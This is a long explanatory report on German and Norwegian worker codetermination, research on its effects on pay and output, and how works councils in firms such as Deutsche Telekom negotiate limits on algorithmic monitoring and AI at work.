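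In a company with 1,500 employees and a board of twelve, the four worker directors lose eight to four if the shareholders' side is united. In a company with 30,000 employees, if the board of twenty splits evenly, the chair, whom the shareholders' side can choose, casts a second, tie-breaking vote. The Social Democrats wanted real equality when they extended workers' right to half the seats to large companies in 1976, but their coalition partner, the business-friendly Free Democrats, insisted on the tie-breaker. Coal and steel companies kept the older rule of equal numbers plus a neutral member.

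Worker directors can therefore block a decision only if some shareholder representatives join them. Unlike a works council, a supervisory board discusses who should lead the company and whether to build a plant, and it is unlikely to discuss how many weeks a warehouse keeps its scanner records. A worker director may hear about an automation program long before anyone installs it. But for someone who objects to how a manager times the work, nine council members with rights under section 87 are more useful than ten of the twenty board seats. Economists have collected a good deal of evidence on whether either arrangement changes pay or output.

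### Who has no council

Employees may elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent employees, but someone has to call a meeting and stand for election, and in many small firms nobody does. Jäger and Schoefer put the share of German workers with a works council at about 40 percent. That is far above the share of American private-sector workers with a union contract, but most German workers still have no one who can invoke section 87.

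The act does not cover senior executives or the genuinely self-employed. The exclusion of the self-employed matters in trades such as delivery, where some companies use contractors. Civil servants have staff councils under separate laws. Customers and other non-employees affected by a company's software have no part in the procedure.

The law may also change. In July 2026 Covington reported that the governing coalition wanted to make it easier and faster for employers to introduce AI while respecting codetermination. It expected employers' associations and unions to work out proposals, possibly including amendments to the act.

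### Norway's data agreements

Norwegian unions obtained some of the same powers by contract in the 1970s. The Iron and Metal Workers' Union, worried about computer systems for planning and controlling production, began a project with the Norwegian Computing Center early in the decade. The researchers included Kristen Nygaard, who co-designed the programming language Simula. They had planned to write reports for the union, but soon decided that reports were useless unless someone acted on them, and that the project's results should be the actions the union and its local branches took. Workers at several plants formed groups to study the systems their managers were buying.

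Local contracts on computer systems, known as data agreements, followed. In 1975 the national federations of unions and employers signed a general agreement. It required employers to inform workers' representatives about new systems before installing them, in language that people without technical training could understand. Employees could elect a data steward, a union representative who specialized in computer systems and could see the documentation. The parties also had to set rules for the personal data a company collected. In 1977 the Working Environment Act gave employees the right to be informed about such systems and to take part in designing them.

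The data steward gave Norwegian unions their own technical knowledge more than forty years before German law made it easier for works councils to hire an expert on AI. A steward who worked in the plant could also follow a system after its introduction, when an outside expert would have left. But the agreements gave no general right to refuse a system, and stewards had nothing like the German conciliation committee to back their objections. An employer who had informed and consulted his workers could usually go ahead. The agreements therefore relied on strong unions, which Norway had, with more than half of its employees belonging to one.

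## What has codetermination been found to change?

In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that codetermination would cripple companies required to adopt it. Workers who shared control of a company would start "eating it up" by turning its assets into income for themselves. Investors would then stay away, and the country would end up with less capital, more unemployment and lower wages. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) compared this prediction with the research published since.

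Economists call the mechanism hold-up. Suppose a company can spend €1 million on a machine that will bring in €1.2 million over its life. Once the machine is in place, worker directors help push through raises that take a quarter of the proceeds, or €300,000. The owners get back only €900,000. If they expect this, they won't buy the machine, and the workers won't get the raises.

Supporters of codetermination expected it to raise output. An employer who wants workers to learn skills that are useful only in his plant has to promise them security or better pay later, and they may not believe him. Workers' representatives who can see the accounts can tell whether he is keeping his word. Jensen and Meckling thought that companies would adopt codetermination without a law if it were profitable. But an employer may prefer a large share of a small profit to a smaller share of a bigger one. A company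 that adopts codetermination when its rivals do not may also narrow its pay differences and lose its best people to them.

Simply comparing companies with and without worker directors doesn't show what effect the directors have. In Norway, for example, workers at companies with worker directors earn more and have steadier earnings, but those companies also tend to be larger and more unionized. Once researchers account for these differences, little or no gap in earnings or stability remains. The best studies therefore use changes in the law that treated otherwise similar companies differently.

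### The German reform of 1994

Until 1994, almost every German stock corporation, regardless of size, had to give workers a third of the seats on its supervisory board. Limited liability companies had to do so only if they had more than 500 employees. The conservative-liberal government wanted to extend this threshold to stock corporations, but the Social Democrats, who controlled the upper house, wanted to keep the old rule. In late May they reached a last-minute compromise. Existing corporations would keep their worker directors permanently, and those that registered on or after August 10, 1994 would have none unless they had more than 500 employees.

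Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared corporations that registered in the two years before that date with those that registered in the two years after. They also made the same comparison for limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect, because if older companies simply paid more, the difference would appear there too. Owners could have biased the comparison by delaying registration until August, but the researchers found no sign of this, and the compromise had come too late for much planning.

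Researchers used social security records to estimate how much more each company paid than other employers would pay the same people. Corporations with worker directors paid 0.4 to 2.3 percent more, depending on the method, and none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. The data rule out an effect above about 4 percent, or €1,600 a year on a €40,000 salary. American union members typically earn 10 to 20 percent more than comparable nonmembers. The data rule out a gap that large, but not the much smaller raises that some economists have found when American workers form a new union.

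Contrary to Jensen and Meckling's prediction about investment, corporations with worker directors had, if anything, more machinery and buildings, both in total and per worker. They also produced 2 to 8 percent more value per worker, but their workers did not get a larger share of that value. With or without worker directors, a company that produced 10 percent more per worker paid about 0.7 percent more.

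These were mostly small companies, since fewer than 7 percent of the newer corporations ever reached 500 employees. The results are therefore weak evidence about the large companies in which workers hold half the seats, where the evidence is older and less consistent. In the studies that Jäger and colleagues review, workers in companies with half the seats earned about 3 percent less than those in companies with a third, but were safer from layoffs in a slump. When coal and steel companies had to adopt full parity in 1951, wages rose by 5 or 6 percent in iron and steel but not in mining. In companies with one-third representation, 57 percent of executives called it an advantage and 19 percent a disadvantage. Where workers had half the seats, 34 percent called it an advantage and 38 percent a disadvantage.

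### Finland, France and ten national reforms

In 1991, Finland gave workers a right to representation in companies with at least 150 employees. The two sides negotiated its form, and if they could not agree, workers could claim a fifth of the seats on whichever board or management group the company chose. Only about a quarter of the companies that took up representation used this fallback. Many of the others set up advisory councils or gave workers a seat without an equal vote. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2021), in *Voice at Work*, compared companies above and below the 150-employee threshold, before and after the law.

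Output per worker rose by an estimated 7 percent, though the plausible range runs from under 1 percent to nearly 14. Wages rose by 1.6 percent, an estimate that was only marginally significant. Workers in the covered companies quit about as often as before, which counts against the popular theory that people who can complain are less likely to leave. But the rate at which they lost their jobs and went without work fell by about 2 percentage points, or 14 percent, during a recession in Finland.

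The French reform is a harder test, because unions and employers in France are much more hostile to each other. A law of August 2015 lowered the threshold for mandatory employee directors from 5,000 employees in France to 1,000, and companies had until their first ordinary general meeting after January 1, 2017 to appoint them. But another law already required companies of that size to offer retraining leave to workers they dismissed in groups, so a simple comparison at the threshold would mix the effects of the two rules. *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) therefore measures how the gap between companies above and below the threshold changed after 2015.

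In most of their estimates, wages did not change significantly. Companies with employee directors parted with fewer workers and used fewer fixed-term contracts, and their performance did not suffer. Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux (2025) studied the earlier French law of 2013 in *Labor empowerment in corporate boards* and also found no effect on performance. One reason may be that employee directors had little access to board committees, where large boards do much of their work.

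All of these studies could miss an effect on the whole economy. If competition forces every employer to pay about the same, a rule that covers some companies will not change their wages relative to other companies' wages, even though a rule that covered most companies might raise wages everywhere. To look for such an effect, Jäger, Noy and Schoefer examined ten reforms in 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019. For each reform, they built a comparison country out of the others. For a Finnish reform of 1978, they took countries that had no reform between 1968 and 1988 and weighted them so that the mixture resembled Finland in growth, wages and investment over the previous ten years. They then checked whether Finland diverged from the mixture after the reform.

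Countries that passed codetermination reforms saw no clear change in wage growth, labor's share of income, productivity, investment or inequality. Strikes did not become rarer. Union membership may have risen after seven or eight years, but by then it was the 1980s, when unions were shrinking faster in some countries than in others for many reasons. The estimates are imprecise because they cover only ten reforms, most of which only extended rights that workers already had in some form. The estimates do not rule out a modest effect in either direction, though they probably rule out the collapse that Jensen and Meckling expected.

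So the 1979 prediction has failed where researchers could test it well. Its defenders could fairly reply that a minority of directors cannot take much from a company, and that nobody has tested what would happen if workers had real control.

### Why the effects are small

Jäger and Schoefer think the effects are small partly because worker representatives lack authority. Worker directors are nearly always in the minority, and outside a few countries, works councils and similar bodies can only ask for information and give advice. Harju and colleagues surveyed 111 Finnish worker representatives with the help of a major union. Fewer than 5 percent thought they could affect strategic decisions, and fewer than 20 percent thought they could affect wages. Between 25 and 40 percent believed they had some influence over working conditions, staff wellbeing or cooperation with managers. One said that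 "we can't make any decisions, everything comes already decided". Only a fifth of those approached replied, but union-backed representatives have no obvious reason to play down their own importance.

Jäger and Schoefer also suggest that many European managers consult their workers even when no law requires it. In a 2013 survey, just under half of managers in workplaces without representatives said that workers had taken part in the latest important decision. Where there were representatives, 60 percent said that the representatives had. By 2019, about 55 percent of managers without representatives said that workers influenced their working conditions, compared with about 45 percent of managers with them. This is weak evidence, because a manager who has never dealt with a works council may count an informal conversation as involvement. The French results also count against it as a full explanation,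 since French labor relations are far from cooperative and the effects there were much the same.

The remaining explanation, which Jäger, Noy and Schoefer called their most speculative in 2021, is that unions, industry-wide agreements and employment law already do most of what codetermination might do. If so, worker directors should have larger effects where union agreements cover fewer people. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining looked for this pattern in Germany and did not find it, and neither have most studies of works councils.

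The best-supported explanation is that worker representatives lack authority. This would also explain why they report the most influence over everyday working conditions, where the law gives them the most say. Effects should therefore be easier to find in works councils than in boardrooms, particularly in Germany, where employers need the councils' consent on some matters.

### Robots in plants with and without a council

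Employees at German plants decide whether to elect a works council, and the plants where they do are usually larger and more productive, and pay better. No reform has abolished councils in some plants and kept them in others, so it is hard to separate the effect of councils from these other differences. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, tried to get around this by comparing how the arrival of a plant's first robots affected its workers, with and without a council.

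Their data came from an official survey of German workplaces, linked to the employment records of everyone who worked in them. They picked plants that first used robots between 2015 and 2018, and looked at production workers aged 25 to 60 who had been there for at least two years. They matched each of these workers with someone in a plant that had never used robots. The two had to be of the same sex, work in the same industry and type of job, and have similar pay, experience and plant size. Their plants also had to match on whether they had a works council. This gave them a sample of 17,721 workers in 718 plants, and they followed the workers for three years after the robots arrived.

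| What happened to production workers after the first robots, compared with their matches | Plants with a works council | Plants without one |
|---|---|---|
| Still working at the plant | About 4 percentage points more likely | No gain |
| Working anywhere, after three years | No change | About 1 point less likely |
| Pay of routine manual workers who stayed | Roughly steady | Fell |

Older workers were most at risk. Without a council, workers aged 55 to 60 were about 3 percentage points less likely to have a job anywhere three years after their plant adopted robots, and having a council offset about 2 points of that loss. Younger workers who left usually found other jobs. Among routine manual workers, whose tasks are the easiest for robots to take over, pay rose to about 3.5 percent higher in plants with councils than in plants without them. Councils do not negotiate wages, but they have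 a say in each worker's pay grade, so they can resist a downgrade when a machine makes a job simpler.

Plants with councils had about as many robots per worker as plants without, and a larger share of their robots were the powerful kind that has to be fenced off. The share of workers in training was about 5 percentage points higher in plants with councils before the changeover and 14.5 points higher during it. Plants with councils also hired fewer new people, so some of the protection for existing workers probably kept outsiders from getting jobs there.

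Findeisen and colleagues suggest that councils discourage weak investments, because a company that has to keep and retrain the workers a robot displaces will buy only robots that raise output enough to cover the cost. Output per worker did rise faster in plants with councils. But each comparison in this part of the study has fewer than 300 observations, with some plants counted more than once, and the authors do not claim that it shows cause and effect. Well-run companies may simply be more likely to have a council, train their staff and buy good robots.

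The evidence on jobs is stronger, though the same doubt applies to a lesser degree. Matching can remove differences that the researchers measured, such as size and pay, but not ones they didn't, such as a management that values loyalty. The researchers got similar results when they allowed for other investments made at the same time. The councils' effect also depended on the local job market. They protected jobs where employers could easily have replaced the workers they lost, but where replacing them would have been hard, plants without councils kept their people just as well.

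An employer can install a robot without the council's consent. Findeisen and colleagues think councils get results on robots because managers need their cooperation on other matters. A plant manager who wants to change the shift schedule next month, for example, has good reason to compromise on retraining this month. If they are right, councils can use a legal power over one subject to bargain over others.

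### Monitoring

Wages and investment are poor measures of how councils use their strongest power, which is over devices that can monitor employees. In the earlier warehouse example, the council won limits on what managers could see and how they could use it. A picker's pay would be the same as before and the company would have spent about as much on software, so an economist studying payroll records and balance sheets would find no effect from the council.

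*Contested Transparency* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2023) examined monitoring directly. It used a 2019 survey that asked managers at more than 21,000 workplaces in 28 European countries whether they used data analytics to monitor employees' performance. Workplaces with employee representatives were more likely to do so. Larger workplaces might both monitor more and be more likely to have representatives, so the paper also compared workplaces just above and just below the sizes at which national laws provide for representation. Those just above still monitored more.

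This may seem odd, since unions have fought over monitoring since managers began timing work with stopwatches. Belloc and colleagues explain it with a model in which workers resent being watched and so work less willingly. Representatives make monitoring harder for the employer, who has to bargain over it and cannot use the data as freely. They also reduce workers' resentment, because someone the workers trust has set limits on what managers may do. Either effect could be larger, and the survey suggests that the second usually is.

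The finding is strong evidence against the idea that representation keeps monitoring software out of European workplaces, but much weaker evidence about whether representatives control how managers use it. The survey recorded only whether a workplace used such software, so a company that ranks every worker by the minute and one that looks only at team averages could both answer yes. Most of the countries give representatives no right to refuse, so the average is a poor guide to Germany. A size threshold can also trigger other rules at the same time, as it did in France, and some of those might affect monitoring.

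Studies of Germany alone have mixed results. Belloc and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Genz and others, which found that councils reduced the use of digital technologies, except in plants where many people did physically demanding work. They also cite a 2023 study by Grund and others, which found that plants with councils used formal appraisals and feedback interviews more often and had more satisfied workers. These results may mean that councils object to tools that gather data without anyone's knowledge and accept ones with clear rules, but neither proves it.

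Other surveys have covered how much influence representatives have over working conditions, and the answers depend heavily on who replies. Ninety-six percent of Swedish managing directors said that representatives had a large or very large influence. Slightly under half of managers across Europe said that it was moderate or great. Only 30 percent of Finnish representatives thought they could improve conditions at their company. These answers cover working conditions in general, from shift times to safety, so they do not show whether a council that agreed to monitoring software on certain terms could hold the employer to those terms.

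## How closely does AI at work resemble time study?

The survey that Belloc and colleagues used did not cover what managers do with monitoring data, but Amazon warehouse workers have described it in some detail. Between September 2020 and June 2022, EunJeong Cheon followed three online communities that these workers ran and interviewed 16 members from 16 warehouses in 12 US states. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports her findings.

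### From a scan to a warning

A picker, who collects customers' orders from the shelves, begins her shift by scanning her badge. From then on the system records every scan under her name. Her scanner directs her to a shelf, where she scans the container she is filling, the shelf and the item, and then moves to the next location. The software measures the time between scans and calculates her "rate", the number of items she handles in an hour.

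Workers in the online communities put the required rate at just over 200 items an hour for a new picker and 420 in the busiest season. A picker has 18 seconds for each item at 200 an hour, including walking, and less than 9 at 420. One worker said that breaks counted against the rate. If so, a picker with a target of 200 who takes a 15-minute break in a five-hour stretch has to collect 1,000 items in 4¾ hours, or about 211 an hour.

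The system also counts "time off task", which workers said began after two to five minutes without a scan. Managers can see each picker's rate and gaps on a laptop as they happen, and they ask the picker to account for the time. If the manager accepts the explanation, such as a stopped conveyor or a scanner that logged the picker out, he clears the record. If not, he can give a verbal warning and take further disciplinary action. One interviewee said that more than two hours of time off task meant "instant termination". Another said that a worker who reached 99.6 percent of the rate without a good excuse had underperformed.

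The manager therefore has a lot of discretion, and several workers thought it helped to be on good terms with him. Managers can also edit the records, and one worker said that some managers hid hours in the system to improve their own figures. Not all workers knew how the measuring worked. One man found out only after his managers told him his rate in his first week and he wondered how they knew it.

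Amazon's workers found ways to manipulate their scanning records. One picker printed copies of the barcodes and scanned them all while standing still. A man stowing ten identical books scanned one of them ten times and then shelved the pile. Friends scanned items for each other so that bathroom trips would not show up. Taylor's machinists hid how fast they could work, because a good day might become the new standard. Amazon's workers already struggled to meet their standard, so they mostly made themselves look faster. Cheon and Erickson doubt that the company will try hard to stop this, since the tricks keep rates high. But if managers ever set targets from the recorded rates, the tricks would raise the target for everyone.

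This account comes entirely from workers, whom Cheon found in forums where people go to complain and ask for help. Many others refused to talk to her, and Amazon may have changed its system since 2022. The interviewees disagreed about details such as the length of a gap, but their descriptions of how the system worked were largely consistent.

### Scoring every call

Call centers have timed their staff for decades. *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) draws on interviews with 34 call-center workers in Britain and Greece in 2022 and early 2023. At BT, the British telecommunications company, software measured how long advisers spoke to each customer, how long they took to be ready for the next one, and their "adherence", or how closely they kept to their schedules. An adviser who left for a 10 a.m. break at 10:01 lost adherence, even if a customer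 had kept them on the line. An interviewee remembered an older colleague who listened to the customer before starting on the work. His cases took too long, and the company eventually "managed" him out.

Timing a call doesn't measure how well the agent handled it. Supervisors used to judge that by listening to a sample of calls, but AI now lets them score every call. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers in British call centers. Of the agents in telecommunications and finance, 81.3 percent said their employer recorded them constantly. The recordings usually go through sentiment analysis software, which estimates the mood of a conversation.

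Union representatives said that up to 40 percent of an agent's variable pay could depend on the scores, which would be £100 of a £250 monthly bonus. Some agents saw their scores fall and could not find out why. Managers and software suppliers told them that the software judged only the technical content of a call, but many representatives suspected that an accent could lower an agent's score. People minded the software less where agents could easily get a manager to review a bad score. In other centers reviews were hard to get, and many managers did not seem to understand the scoring well.

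The practice is spreading beyond the big call centers. According to Tech Times' *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026), Co-op Legal Services, a British legal business, uses AI from OpenAI to grade its staff's calls on more than 50 criteria.

### The scanner and the stopwatch

| | Time study | Warehouse scanners | AI call scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | A few cycles of one job | Every scan, all shift | Every call |
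| What the worker can see | Usually an observer with a watch | Her own rate, though not always how the system gets it | The score, often without the criteria |
| Where opinion enters | Pace rating and rest allowance | The target, and which excuses a manager accepts | The criteria, and how the software interprets speech |
| Who supplies it | The employer's engineer or a consultant | The employer | Often an outside company |
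| What changes the standard | A new study | A new target, for example at peak season | New criteria or new software |

Both techniques turn work into a number, and both give managers knowledge that only the workers used to have. A manager can learn from the scans that people picking in one aisle are 10 percent slower than elsewhere, and from the calls which questions his staff keep struggling with. The scanner also gives workers their instructions, as Taylor's planning department did. Taylor wanted each man to have written instructions a day ahead, while the picker gets hers one item at a time.

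The warehouse rate is calculated more like the Navy's statistical standards than like a time study. It is output divided by hours, though for one person and not for a whole storehouse, and nobody has to judge whether the picker was working at 110 or 120 percent of normal pace. But a time study at least gave each job its own time, while a warehouse rate can lump together a chocolate bar and a popcorn machine, which Taylor would have thought sloppy. One picker said she did a lot of chocolate bars first so that she could take longer on the popcorn machine later.

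Constant measurement probably matters more to workers than any of this. Merrick left once he had timed a molder, and after that the arsenal needed to know only how long each casting took. A scanner also records the pauses. The measurement can be hard to notice too, though that is not entirely new, since Taylor's colleague had hidden stopwatches in a notebook.

Outside suppliers aren't new either. Bedaux's clients bought their standards from a consultant. But a union could ask for the Bedaux engineer's figures, or time the job itself. It can't check a score for tone that way unless it knows the criteria, and the employer may not know them. An employer can also change what it measures much more easily than before. Many American contracts forbade a new standard time unless the method of work had changed. At BT, by contrast, an adviser said supervisors would "chop and change" what they monitored,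 and a supervisor said directors wanted a different problem fixed every month.

### Is it "digital Taylorism"?

Many writers think AI at work resembles time study closely enough to call it digital Taylorism. The economist Laura Nurski accepts the comparison in *Algorithmic management is the past, not the future of work* (2021), published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel. She thinks Taylor's *Principles of Scientific Management* reads like a modern guide to managing with data, and that AI might finally make his perfectly planned workplace possible.

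The labor historian Görkem Akgöz is more cautious in *Old Wine in New Bottles, or Novel Challenges?* (2024), her review of a book by Moritz Altenried that applies the phrase to warehouses, video games, online piecework and social media. She agrees that the phrase brings out real continuities, but thinks it is too abstract to suit such different workplaces equally well. Taylorism itself varied with the country, the industry and the strength of the labor movement. One of Altenried's cases, the Berlin office of a Chinese-owned games company, has a works council, which Akgöz traces to what German workers won after 1918. She also points out that managers on colonial plantations used standardized tasks, and even the stopwatch, long before European factories did.

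Akgöz also agrees with the sociologist Harold Wilensky, who predicted in 1960 that automation would give top managers the same control over middle managers that scientific management had given supervisors over workers. The call-center managers who cannot explain a score to their own staff seem to support this.

Dencik and colleagues object to putting the technology at the center. Most of the people they interviewed blamed supervisors, directors and the business of running cheap call centers. "It's the supervisor," said a worker in Greece. A BT adviser had heard from someone senior in personnel that managers who wanted to get rid of someone would find something in the system. This is a good reason to expect little from a rule that covers only software. Still, a hostile supervisor in the 1990s heard only a sample of a person's calls, and a system that records everything makes it much easier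 to find a fault.

The phrase suits the Amazon picker well. It is much less use for an accountant whose employer gives her a program that drafts reports.

### How many workplaces use it

The broadest survey comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. It asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The percentages below come from the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* and, for conversations, from *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* by TUAC, the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD.

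| Firms using software that | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| does any of the 15 things | 90 | 79 | 40 |
| instructs workers | about 90 | 69 | 25 |
| monitors workers | about 90 | 67 | 32 |
| evaluates workers | about 90 | 35 | 11 |
| monitors conversations, calls or emails | 55 | 6 | 8 |

These figures are high partly because the definition is wide. A firm counts if it has a program that assigns shifts or records working time, with or without AI. The shares reported by employees are lower. In 2024, according to Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), 19 percent of employees in the European Union (EU) said that a computer program monitored their performance, 18 percent that one allocated their tasks, and 10 percent that one set their hours. Such programs were most common among clerical workers, technicians and machine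 operators, in offices as well as factories. Freelancers who work through online platforms face far more of this management. In a survey described in WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026), three-quarters reported constant time tracking and half said the platform monitored their screens.

In October 2026 the European Commission published a poll of small and mid-sized firms, in which 42 percent used AI or algorithmic management. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 36 percent of those users monitored performance this way, which comes to about 15 percent of all the firms polled. Some reports made it sound as if the 36 percent applied to all the firms.

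EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that nine in ten firms surveyed said people make the decisions, and that only 2 percent of decisions were fully automated. But software can still shape the decisions people make. A person decides whether to warn the Amazon picker, but the software picks out the gap, and she has to prove that it wasn't her fault. In the OECD survey, 28 percent of managers who used such tools said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27 percent could not easily follow the software's logic.

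Almost two-thirds of the firms in the OECD survey said they consulted workers or their representatives about the software. TUAC, which has an interest in the matter, says the consultations were mainly with managers. If so, a firm could have answered yes after consulting only its supervisors. Pannini and Benassi found that British call centers often consulted staff only after deciding to adopt the system.

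### Strain and job quality

Eurofound found that employees whose work a program monitors, assigns or schedules report heavier demands, especially on their pace. Of these uses, performance monitoring had the strongest link with poor health. People in already stressful jobs reported slightly more exhaustion and conflict between work and family if a program also monitored them. Automated scheduling may have helped slightly in such jobs.

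Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026), economists at the European Commission's research center, used a different survey of all 27 EU countries and got similar results. Workers under algorithmic management had less freedom, found it harder to take breaks and felt more stress. Software that set the method or pace of work was most strongly associated with less freedom, and workers subject to several tools fared worse than those subject to one.

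These surveys compare different people at one time, so they can't show that the software caused the strain. Employers may install it where the work is already hard and fast-paced. But the results match what the pickers and call-center workers described, and Nurski cites a large body of research that links low control over one's work to heart disease and mental strain. By her account, Europeans gained more control over the order, speed and methods of their work between 2005 and 2015, so AI could reverse that improvement.

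The effects also depend on where people work. Mariscal de Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, found the harm almost entirely in central and eastern Europe, while the effects in western countries were generally neutral. They credit labor market institutions, which tend to be stronger in the west. That is plausible, but the two regions also differ in wages, industries and the kind of work they get from foreign companies. Trials of worker consultation would give better evidence. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consultation preserved the productivity gains and improved the jobs. This evidence is limited because the experiment was small and Germany is used to works councils.

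### Measuring workers, deciding about them and doing their work

"AI at work" covers at least three uses, which need different kinds of oversight.

Of the uses of AI at work, measuring workers is the closest to Taylor's stopwatch, and much of what unions learned about time study still applies. Workers need to know what the system records, who sees the records, how long the employer keeps them and how managers chose the target. People who do the job can judge whether the target is reasonable, and a trained union steward could check the figures if the employer shared them.

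AI that makes decisions about workers may rank applicants, assign shifts, set bonuses or recommend discipline. Workers need to know the reasons for these decisions as well as the target, and they need a person with the authority to reverse them. For *Humanless Resources?* (2026), the campaigning group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms and found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Two time-study men might also rate the same worker differently, at 110 and 120 percent, but a steward could ask them why. A rejected applicant has no steward to ask on her behalf, and may never know that a program scored her.

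AI that does people's work is very different from time study. It raises the questions that came up over containers on the docks and robots in German plants, such as who keeps a job, who gets retrained and who shares the savings. AI use has also spread quickly. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) reports that 30 percent of EU workers used AI tools. Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) cites a European Central Bank survey in which 44 percent of employed people in the euro area used AI at least weekly. The two surveys asked different people, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of growth.

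Even this use can affect the pace of work, which was Taylor's subject. Aloisi and De Stefano warn that employers may expect more output because AI supposedly makes workers efficient, even when those workers spend much of the day correcting it. In *Study finds AI introduction has worsened conditions and rising emotional labour*, Lee (2026) reports that call-center staff in South Korea found their work harder after AI arrived, and quotes one who was now working an extra hour after each shift.

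Suppose half of an agent's calls are simple and take 4 minutes, and half are difficult and take 10, so that she averages 7 minutes a call. Her employer then buys software that answers the simple ones. Her average rises to 10 minutes, although she is working at the same speed as before. If her manager keeps the old target of 7 minutes, she has to work about 43 percent faster to meet it (10/7 = 1.43), although he has not timed anything.

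## How have works councils used their powers over AI?

A works council at a German call center could probably have insisted on terms before the software went live, because works councils there have a say over most programs that record how employees work. Deutsche Telekom, the former state telephone company, also runs call centers, and its works councils have done more with this power than most.

### Deutsche Telekom's AI manifesto

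Telekom's customer-service company already had a joint committee for new software, the Digi-Board, and in 2020 its works council and managers extended their agreement on digital technology to AI. Ranft and Wannöffel (2026), in *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI*, report that the board has equal numbers from each side and meets every four weeks. It judges how risky a planned system is and can approve or reject it. The rest of Telekom copied much of this. In October 2022 the group works council, which represents employees across the whole company, signed an "AI manifesto" with management.

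*Human-centered AI through employee participation* (Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues, 2024) describes its terms. Telekom must tell employees when they are dealing with a learning machine. Only people may make decisions that have legal effects on an employee, and anyone indirectly affected by a system's conclusion can ask for a review. Telekom may not use AI to analyze or influence employees' emotions or state of mind. That would probably rule out scoring an agent's tone of voice, as some British call centers do, though software that analyzes only the customer's mood might be allowed.

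A joint group of experts sorts each planned system into one of five levels by the harm it could do to employees. A program that searches technical manuals would presumably be at level 1, where the council needs no new rules. Level 2 covers systems that narrow an employee's own decisions, and managers must assess the risks and explain the system to its users. Levels 3 and 4 cover systems that might use sensors to register what employees do. These need approval in advance, and Telekom may have to give them up. Level 5 covers systems that could monitor performance and affect pay. The council rejects these unless an evaluation shows that nobody can use them that way.

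Telekom's managers tell the works council about a system as early as possible, and the two sides write a short profile of it. If they find it harmless, the company's general agreement on IT systems applies without further negotiation. If the system is at level 2 or above, they usually renegotiate the parts of the agreement it affects.

Telekom's works council used to negotiate a separate agreement for each new tool, which took too long. Even harmless software still needs the council's consent, but with the five risk levels the council gives that consent in advance and spends its time on riskier systems. Managers can also introduce most systems sooner.

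Council members told the researchers that they had rarely needed their veto, and that when they did, it was often because of a misunderstanding. Managers may have been dropping objectionable ideas before proposing them, or the council may have been accepting systems it could have opposed. It is unclear which happened, because Haipeter and colleagues relied on the company's agreements and on interviews with council members, with whom they worked closely. They also wrote about a year after the manifesto, when both sides were still learning to use it.

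### Telekom, IBM and Siemens

Few works councils start from as strong a position as Telekom's. Nearly 80 percent of the company's employees belonged to a union, and the government still held almost a third of the shares in 2022. The group council has 27 members and a committee of IT specialists.

In 2020, IBM Germany's group works council and management added a separate agreement on AI to their existing agreement on IT systems, which ruled out monitoring people's performance and behavior. Council members, representatives of severely disabled employees, personnel staff and IBM engineers first attended a series of workshops, where they learned how the technology worked and listed what the agreement should cover. They paid most attention to keeping humans in charge of decisions and preventing discrimination.

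Siemens, which also develops AI, had no general agreement on the technology by 2023. Its managers had to describe each application's tasks and likely effects on jobs on an "AI card". The works council had won guidelines on data protection and storage, but it dealt with applications only after the company introduced them, and it was waiting for the European Union to define AI.

These councils could call on colleagues who understood the technology because their companies made it. Haipeter and colleagues expect representatives to have much less influence in companies that buy AI from outside suppliers, as most do.

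*Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) also compares works councils at three German information-technology and telecom companies to find when workers gain influence over AI. Virginia Doellgast, a labor scholar at Cornell University, and her colleagues reviewed negotiations on AI around the world. They concluded that such talks achieve more where employers cannot easily escape them (for example, by outsourcing the work), where institutions support workers' collective voice, and where unions include less protected workers. Telekom seems to meet at least the second condition unusually well.

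Doellgast also took part in *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services*, a study of telecom call centers in Germany and Norway. It found that worker representatives in both countries had acted to protect employees' privacy. Doellgast discussed the study with Greco (2023) in *Research offers insight into AI protections for workers*, calling legal rights "crucial" but saying that countries could give workers a say in different ways.

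### What a works agreement on AI contains

A council that wants its own agreement can start from the model agreement that Ranft and Wannöffel published for a joint office of the Ruhr University Bochum and IG Metall, the metalworkers' union. They worked on it with the managers and works councils of three companies. Employers don't have to accept it, and many would want to offer less.

| Subject | What the model agreement provides |
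|---|---|
| Coverage | Every employee at the site, including those working from home. The parties can add temporary workers and students |
| Purpose | The company does not aim to cut jobs or lower pay grades by using AI |
| Assessment | Before buying a system, the employer describes its risks and the jobs it affects, and a joint commission helps to assign it to one of four risk categories |
| Trial | Up to three months, which both sides can extend once by three more, with a joint review at the end |
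| Time standards | The council takes part in every time study and must agree to the results |
| Training | Before the system goes into use, during paid working time |
| Pay | Nobody drops a pay grade because of AI, and more demanding work leads to a review of the grade |
| Monitoring | Managers may not use the system's data to judge, compare or discipline employees |
| Job cuts | No layoffs when the company introduces a system. It offers transfers or retraining instead |
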